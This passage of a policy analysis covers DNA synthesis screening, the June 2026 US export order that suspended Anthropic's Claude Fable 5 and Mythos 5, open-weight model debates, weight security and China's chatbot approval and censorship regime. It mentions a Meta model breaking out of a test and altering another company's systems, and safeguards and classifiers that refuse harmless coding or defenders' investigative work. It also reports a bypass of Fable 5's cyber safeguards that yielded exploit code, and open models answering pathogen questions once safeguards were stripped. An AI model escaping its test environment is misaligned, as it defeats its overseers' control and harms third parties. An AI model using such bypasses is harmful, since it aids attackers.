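Early increases in screening reduce risk only a little and later ones reduce it more, which fits IFP's finding that risk falls quickly only once more than half of suppliers screen. The 50% figure is an assumption, but the result depends heavily on it. If nobody reported failed orders and no buyer gave up, a buyer would always succeed eventually, even if every supplier screened. Reports to the police are therefore as important as refusals.

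The model also assumes that buyers cannot tell which suppliers don't screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. The November policy is hard to reconcile with this advice, since scientists can comply only if they know which suppliers have qualified. A law covering every supplier would avoid the problem.

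### Test orders and foreign suppliers

An outsider can detect a breach much as GEMA did with ChatGPT, by making a request and seeing what comes back. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group that supports S. 3741, reports that several US companies asked no questions before shipping fragments of viruses on the government's list of dangerous agents to home addresses. IFP received a short piece of the Ebola genome at a co-working space. Researchers have kept the detailed results of other tests private to avoid advertising suppliers with weak screening. This is sensible, but the public then has to trust regulators to follow up.

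Screening applies whether the design came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a model trained in another country, but the supplier's location still matters. The November policy reaches foreign suppliers indirectly, because American grant money cannot go to those that fail to qualify. The 2024 framework already had some effect of this kind when a German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for US grants. S. 3741 would go further and bind any company that sells to people in the United States, wherever it is. Neither the policy nor the bill covers a purchase when the buyer and supplier are both abroad, and a virus released there could still reach America. Leading Chinese suppliers already take precautions, and the consortium has members in China, but a mandate that leaves out a third of the world's suppliers cannot meet IFP's target.

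### Benchtop machines and short fragments

A benchtop synthesiser prints DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees an order. The November policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new machines and merely encourages manufacturers to trade in or buy back old ones. A machine already in a laboratory is therefore a little like a downloaded model, because new rules are hard to apply to it, although nobody can copy it for free. Few machines are in use so far, and they make fairly short pieces of DNA. IFP thinks manufacturers should build in the controls now, before thousands more are in use. However, Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works on the problem full-time.

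The policy covers orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, but Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about what someone could assemble from shorter ones. Up to five times as many companies make short fragments as make gene-length DNA, and it is harder to tell what a short fragment is for. Monrad and colleagues write that, because assembly techniques have improved, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. S. 3741 would have suppliers submit information on sensitive orders to a shared, privacy-protecting system that could detect a buyer splitting an order among several companies.

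### Harms that need no DNA order

Some biological harms never involve a DNA supplier. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 contained bacteria that the FBI traced to an army laboratory. Someone who already has a live pathogen does not need to build its genome, and can modify it without synthetic DNA. Some toxins come from plants or wild bacteria. Screening also does not address natural epidemics or laboratory accidents.

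Other controls apply to some of these routes. American law, for example, requires laboratories to register before they handle the most dangerous pathogens. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on live pathogens, plasmids (small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes), and contract laboratories that do experiments for customers. Gronvall supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against epidemics of any origin.

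## The June 2026 export order on Claude models and the dispute over open weights

Unlike DNA screening, a rule that the outgoing Biden administration wrote in January 2025 applied to the model itself, through its weights. It used export law, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technical information go abroad. Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model, one whose weights had not been published, to any country if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, chose training computation as a reasonable stand-in for ability. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains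 that the rule also applied to some developers abroad, because it covered weights produced on advanced chips made with American technology.

Published weights were exempt regardless of the model's size. Closed models weaker than the strongest published one were also exempt, so each powerful open release would have shortened the list of controlled models.

American export rules have long exempted most published software and information, meaning material that anyone can obtain without restriction. One reason is practical, since a licence cannot keep a file from a foreign government that can download it. The other is constitutional. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the exemption to one in sanctions law for "informational materials" and traces both to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an online essay, objects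 that the exemption left most open development outside the controls. But the controls could still have protected a lead that American companies held in secret, the only kind an export licence can protect.

Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". That left the export control list with no entry for model weights.

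### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

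At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, with immediate effect. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to certain customers in China. This one covered access to both models by any foreign national anywhere, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

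David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models on this standard would halt new releases across the industry.

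Anthropic's later tests support its account of the danger, though the government has not published its own evidence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar point, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

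On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes early access for officials to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research.

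Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. But the classifier interrupts harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic now passes those requests to an older model.

The episode shows how much power a government has over a hosted model. After one letter, the company withdrew its product worldwide in less than seven hours, and any user could see that it had complied. But the order was aimed at foreigners and affected everyone, and it ended without a rule that other companies could follow. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that private letters settled the matter and that nobody published a standard for what had triggered the order or what satisfied the government. It warns that companies may report fewer vulnerabilities if openness leads to recalls. The government also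 asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

Anthropic does not oppose such a power in principle. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the answer is sent to them, but the weights stay on a server, usually in the United States. Whether anything has been exported depends on what counts as having crossed the border. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

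| What the export might be | How well it fits the law | Whom a control would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Well: they are the technology itself | Foreign staff who can reach the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Particular answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Users who ask for dangerous material |
| Any use of the model | Poorly: export law has not traditionally covered online software services | Every foreign user |

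Commerce took the broadest view in the June order, relying partly on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Because users of Fable see neither the weights nor the source code, the dispute is about what counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review notes that, according to BIS in 2016, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely having potential access to it. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

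Commerce's best answer is that access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology if a Chinese laboratory can copy much of Fable's ability by training its own model on millions of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. But the regulations treat a similar case differently. The deemed export rule leaves out object code, the translated version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously recover much of the original source code from it.

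The regulation that Commerce cited was also an odd choice because it concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, while the order covered even Canadians and Japanese. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Other laws would not have helped much. Sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services, but sanctions law exempts informational materials. A separate order on foreign technology in American networks concerns imports.

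In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote is evidence that existing law does not already cover such use, though not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes confirm powers that an agency already claims.

Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable counts as informational material. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so customers got the models back without a ruling. A future administration could send the same letter and face the same legal doubts.

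The withdrawn 2025 rule would have given Commerce a clear basis for controlling the weights of both models, assuming their training passed the threshold, but Commerce would still have lacked a clear basis for controlling ordinary use.

### Kimi K3 and the summer debate

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders, according to Lawfare. Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Independent testers ranked Kimi K3 among the top three models in the world, although Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models.

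American officials responded before the weights were released. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled items without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

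Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies rather than models and now works at OpenAI, said that copying through distillation could not explain away the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. He nevertheless dislikes the prospect of a future dominated by open weights because he thinks they discourage investment in the most advanced models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that Ball misunderstands how markets create value and that a mix of open and closed models spreads defensive tools more widely.

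The security argument for restrictions is stronger than the commercial one. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model sometimes takes only minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expects these models to be capable soon of the kind of hack that OpenAI's models carried out against Hugging Face that month.

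Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If the gap in the British estimate stays the same, open-weight models of similar ability will appear between October 2026 and January 2027, and anyone will be able to run them without a classifier. Safeguards on a hosted model therefore give defenders only some months to repair their systems. The institute compared open models from mid-April, before Kimi K3, so the gap may already be shorter.

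But defenders use open models too. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it had to feed real attack commands to an AI system. The safeguards on leading American models blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without sending its sensitive data elsewhere. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days. Uren concludes that an outright American ban on foreign open models makes no sense.

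Industry groups have campaigned hard against a ban on open-weight models. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, led the effort over the summer with a new group called the Little Tech Association. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, arguing that lower costs benefit companies in every sector (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But an unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that the leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

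Anthropic's published position is narrower than that. The company objects to distillation and wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. The wording makes no exception for developers that publish their weights, so such rules could heavily burden open models without explicitly banning them.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but thinks the industry campaign went too far when the administration apparently left them out of its voluntary safety reviews. He points to Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke out of a badly configured test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test it less. He would ban only models that fail an assessment.

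### What the government has done since

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation. Sacks suggested that companies' own defences might make government action less urgent.

In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. Two other proposals would restrict what the government buys. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later spent billions of dollars removing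 it. The report recommends building an American alternative and finding out which models are running where.

The comparison is more useful for dependence than for spying. As with DeepSeek's model in Italy, a company that runs its own copy sends no data to China, and replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a phone mast. The committee also worries that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and nobody can rule that out by reading the weights.

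Beijing may settle part of the dispute over open weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping used a July speech both to encourage openness and to call for AI to stay secure and controllable. China has not decided how to balance the two, and it has reportedly considered export limits of its own.

### Where a ban could apply

A ban on open weights could bind five different groups of people.

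| Where the ban applies | Who has to obey | Can an outsider see a breach? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Developers | Yes, at once | Developers abroad; versions already out |
| Download sites | Hugging Face and similar services | Yes | Foreign sites and file-sharing |
| Cloud hosting | Companies that rent out computers | Only if the provider advertises the model | Users with their own machines |
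| Government purchasing | Agencies and their suppliers | Mostly through audits | The private market |
| Business use | Every company | Rarely | Models hidden inside products |

A licence requirement for publication would take effect at the best moment, before anyone has a copy. But it would bind American developers such as Meta and Reflection AI and not Moonshot, so Chinese developers would probably gain market share. The government would also have to narrow the exemption for published software. There is a precedent in encryption software, some of which remains under export rules even after publication unless its author meets certain conditions.

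Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading Kimi, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, such as chips, and does not cover files the company gives away. A listing could slow Moonshot's next model by making computing power harder to get, which is one way to influence a developer abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* holds that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as hardware that inspectors can track by serial number.

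Download sites are easier to regulate. Hugging Face is an American company, and a court can check whether it has removed a file by visiting the page. Copies would remain on Chinese sites and private drives. MacCarthy accepts this but argues that a ban would push dangerous models to the margins of the internet, where most companies and ordinary users would not follow. He is probably right about companies, which have lawyers and could lose customers, but a determined attacker would need only one working link.

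Cloud hosting matters more for large models than for small ones. At one byte per weight, Reflection AI's Beam needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, more than a hundred times what the music model ACE-Step 1.5 needs on a home computer. Most people would have to rent machines to run a model that large, and a government can order Amazon, Google and Microsoft not to offer it. The companies could easily drop it from their catalogues, but detecting a customer who rents an empty machine and loads the model privately is harder and would require them to inspect their customers' work. Such an order would not reach foreign clouds or privately owned servers.

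Legislators have gone furthest on government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on those models. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would require the Defense Department to exclude models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The exclusion would also cover "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model, for example through fine-tuning or distillation. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

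The clause on derivatives closes a loophole, since a supplier could otherwise fine-tune Kimi slightly and give it a new name. But the clause is hard to enforce. An inspector with both sets of weights can often tell that one is a lightly altered copy of the other, but a model trained on Kimi's answers has entirely different weights, so the inspector would need the supplier's training records. A government can require those records as a condition of its own contracts, but it cannot easily do so when the supplier sells to a private buyer. Companies that sell to both government and private customers may avoid Chinese models altogether rather than maintain two versions of their product.

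A ban on business use would have the widest reach and be the hardest to enforce. The House committee found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A shop whose customer service assistant runs on GLM-5.2 does not have to tell anyone. When Commerce banned the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky in 2024, it barred the company from selling or updating its software in the United States but did not punish people who kept using it. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but an open-weight model keeps working without them.

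Commerce banned Kaspersky under the order on foreign technology in American networks. That order covers imports and suited the Fable case badly, but it suits Chinese models much better. It still rests on the same sanctions law, with the same exemption for informational materials. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, and a distributor of Kimi would surely try the same argument.

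### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment forbids the American government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before someone may publish. If weights are speech, a requirement to get a licence before publishing them would be very hard to defend in court. No American court has settled whether weights are speech.

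Two older cases about software had different outcomes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 an appeals panel in California held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing took place. In 2001 an appeals court in New York agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

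Weights look more like the DVD program, because nobody can read an argument in 500 billion numbers the way programmers can read source code. Publishing weights has some scientific value, since researchers learn from studying them, as the experiments on memorisation and on filtered biology show. But most people who download Kimi want to run it. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, examine the problem through this contrast between what a thing expresses and what it does.

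In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) makes a case for First Amendment protection that concerns model outputs, not weights. Bartholdi argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data and shapes a model's guardrails, much as an editor does. A court could accept both points and still treat the weights as the machine that produces the speech. But the government normally may not silence a newspaper by confiscating its presses, so treating weights as a machine would not settle whether the government may restrict them.

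Moonshot, as a foreign company acting abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but its American readers do. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in January 2025 the court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market, largely because the app collects data on its American users. A downloaded model collects no data for its developer, so the government would need a different justification, such as the risk of hacking or biological weapons.

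Of the five kinds of ban, requiring a licence to publish carries the most constitutional risk. Rules for government purchasing are the safest, since the state is choosing its own software. This may help explain why Congress has started with them.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. When judges allow speech to be licensed at all, they usually require clear standards, a quick decision and prompt court review, and they put the burden of justification on the government. The June letter would have failed such a test because it did not explain the danger or give a standard that Anthropic could try to meet.

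### Protecting weights from theft

A developer that keeps its weights secret still has to protect them from theft. A thief gets the whole model without the classifiers around it, and can publish the weights.

California's SB 53 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the abandoned export rule. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar clause. In Europe, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose a systemic risk.

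Neither California nor New York sets a technical standard for security, so a developer can comply with modest security if that is all it promised. Outsiders also have few ways to check compliance. California requires companies to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, and a competent thief would avoid drawing attention to the copy. The laws may still be useful after a disaster, when investigators can compare a company's practice with its published framework.

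A thief could copy a 500-gigabyte file over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second in just over an hour. If the developer limits all traffic leaving the servers to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes more than four and a half days, and someone may notice. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025, together with its biological safeguards. Traffic limits don't help if an employee can walk out with a drive. Banning foreign staff from the weights, as a strict export control would, might remove a few spies, but it would also shut out many of the people who build and secure the models. Rozenshtein warns that it would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

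Because these laws concern unreleased weights, the duty ends when the developer publishes the weights. The laws also do nothing about distillation, which doesn't involve taking the weights, so companies have had to deal with it themselves. In October Anthropic reported that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut by 90% to 99% the amount of model reasoning that distillers could extract. It called on other American providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers would otherwise move to services with weaker protection.

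## China's approval system for chatbots

The June letter to Anthropic stopped a product that was already on sale. In China a company needs state approval before it opens a chatbot to the public, and the review covers the training data, the model and its answers.

A central purpose of the system is political censorship. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises censorship on social media, enforces the measures. But they also cover privacy, copyright and discrimination, and a government with no interest in censorship could use much of the system.

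### Who needs approval

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that use a model only internally, university laboratories, and services that only people abroad can use. A public-facing service must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any general chatbot. An app that merely calls a model already on file only has to register with the local cyberspace office.

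China also uses this system to keep foreign models out. The CAC can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules, although China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, months before the rules existed. For services within China, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, told companies building on someone else's model to choose a filed one. The current standard no longer states this explicitly, but the lighter registration is for apps that call a filed model, so a Chinese shopping app can't simply use Claude.

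### One application

Companies in China that want to open their own chatbots to the public can use the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, as a guide. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which took effect in November 2025. The T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its stated purpose is to support the filing process, so applicants have good reason to follow it. CSET, which translated the text, doubts that the state can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

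| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | None given | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" material |
| The whole dataset, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| The whole dataset, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
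| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

#### The data

A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. The start-up samples 1,000 posts from a foreign forum and finds 62 with illegal or unhealthy content. The standard lists 29 kinds of such content, from calls for subversion to sexism and copyright infringement. At 6.2%, the forum is over the limit, so the company may not collect any of its posts, including the 938 harmless ones.

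With a smaller sample, the forum might have passed. If 6% of its posts are bad and the company checks only 200, it has about a one in three chance of finding ten or fewer, which would keep the forum within the 5% limit. The standard sets no minimum size for this sample, so a company that wants the data can choose to check only a few posts.

A forum with 4.5% bad posts passes the first test, but a dataset made up entirely of such sources would fail the next one, because a sample of 4,000 items would contain about 180 bad ones and the limit is 160. The company therefore has to filter the posts as well as choose the sources. It must also keep records of what it collected, respect robots.txt and get people's consent before training on their personal information. On paper, the consent rule is stricter than the law the European Commission has proposed, which would let developers train on personal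 information without consent.

#### The model

The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk (the 29 for data, plus inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine). The standard defines a model's content as what the model itself produces, before any other processing, so a filter in the app can't help a model pass the test if the model gives 130 bad answers out of 1,000. The company has to change the weights, usually by fine-tuning.

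It could train the model to avoid sensitive subjects, but the last test in the table is meant to catch this. The bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer covers 13 subjects, including China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs". If the questions are spread evenly across subjects, a model that refuses everything about history refuses about 23 of 300, or 7.7%, and fails. To be approved, a model therefore has to talk about Chinese history in an acceptable way.

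#### The service

The start-up then needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and software that checks what users type. It has to suspend people who keep entering illegal material and employ staff to monitor the answers. A model that runs on a phone needs its own keyword filter, which updates whenever the phone is online. Separate rules also require labels on generated images and videos.

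The company files its assessment through the local cyberspace office. CAC teams run their own checks and care most about how the model handles politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment account quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Once the filing is complete, the CAC adds the service to its public list. The company must reassess the model after every important update.

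By the end of 2025, the CAC had completed 748 national filings and local offices had registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC announced 48 more filings for January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 for March and April. By the end of April 2026, the totals were 868 filings and 530 registered apps. At about 30 a month, filings would have passed 1,000 around September.

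Supervision continues after approval. In a 2025 campaign, the CAC had the developer Baichuan drop questionable data sources, and other companies improved their blocking of political content. In July 2026, the CAC reported that the first phase of a new campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products, according to a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is many times the number of approved services, so a lot of products evidently reach the public without approval or under another provider's approval.

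### What approved models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36% and Baidu's 32%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

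The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that general caution or lower ability does not fully explain it. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, 10%, and the version tested was released before the measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove the cause.

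Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested the political pattern more directly. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in Beijing, Washington and an invented town, changing nothing else. The Chinese models refused more often when the place was Beijing. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the people would be marching in support of the government. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors often leave criticism up and remove posts that might bring a crowd together.

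However, the models were less discriminating than the censors. They also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify them. A company gains little by allowing criticism and could lose its licence if it allows too much. Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI* notes that Chinese courts have held providers liable under the measures for what their models generate.

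### The app and the downloaded weights

Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so outsiders can see which restrictions are in the model and which are added by the service. The approval system does not clearly cover publishing weights, because that alone is not a service to the mainland public. But a developer that also runs a chatbot in mainland China has a strong incentive to train one model that will pass approval and use it for both.

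The operator's filter is easy to recognise. In DeepSeek's official app, software on the server monitors the conversation and can interrupt or overwrite an answer about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes such a filter, which the researchers found by accident. When they put questions about company reports to Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's own service rejected 20 of them as "high risk", but the same model answered all 20 through an intermediary. Eight concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, which had mentioned disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Six were about Nintendo, and no one could find a reason for those rejections.

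Such filters are not included when someone downloads the model, but other restrictions are in the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 still censored itself when it ran on somebody else's computer. The paper's dataset contains about 10,000 English questions that three American models classed as harmless but R1 would not answer properly. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but it skipped this step on these questions. In 97% of cases it gave a stock statement favourable to China, and in the rest it refused openly.

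Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found a subtler kind of censorship in DeepSeek's official service. They asked R1 in Chinese about 646 topics on which Chinese censors had removed articles. The service blocked only 12. On another 72, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. This test can wrongly flag an answer that discusses the topic in other words, but it flagged none of 20 unrelated topics.

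CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, has also tested this by running DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In a later CAISI test with more questions, the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English. Chinese speakers outside China who download the model therefore see much more of the censorship than English speakers do. CAISI is not neutral, because it published the DeepSeek results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". But its findings agree with those of the academic studies.

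Newer models may be harder to test. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined open models that answer questions about pictures. Two older Chinese models refused 9% and 11% of politically sensitive prompts, while the newest Chinese model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused 0.1%, less than any of the non-Chinese models. The newer models tended to answer with the state's framing instead. A reader who doesn't already know the subject will probably miss the slant, though anyone would notice a refusal.

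Political influence can also spread through training data, even when no Chinese model is involved. Fortune (2026) reports on research that found Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers use to train language models. The research suggests that censorship inside China can change the answers of American models, but it does not show that Beijing intended to influence them.

### After others retrained them

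Anyone with the weights can try to remove the censorship, and several groups have. Some edited or deleted the weights most closely associated with it, and reported that the resulting models answered political questions and kept most of their other abilities. Such edits would target patterns of internal activity like the one that *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government. Naseh and colleagues got past the restrictions on a local copy of R1 about 98% of the time by wording requests in a particular way, without changing the weights.

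The American search company Perplexity published retrained, "decensored" versions of R1. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested one with 70 billion weights. At full precision, it discussed Tiananmen Square normally. When the researchers rounded its weights to eight bits each, it again refused to discuss Tiananmen and nine other groups of sensitive topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but was serving customers the rounded one. Rounding had also brought back supposedly unlearned material in the privacy experiments. Light retraining can apparently suppress the old behaviour without removing it.

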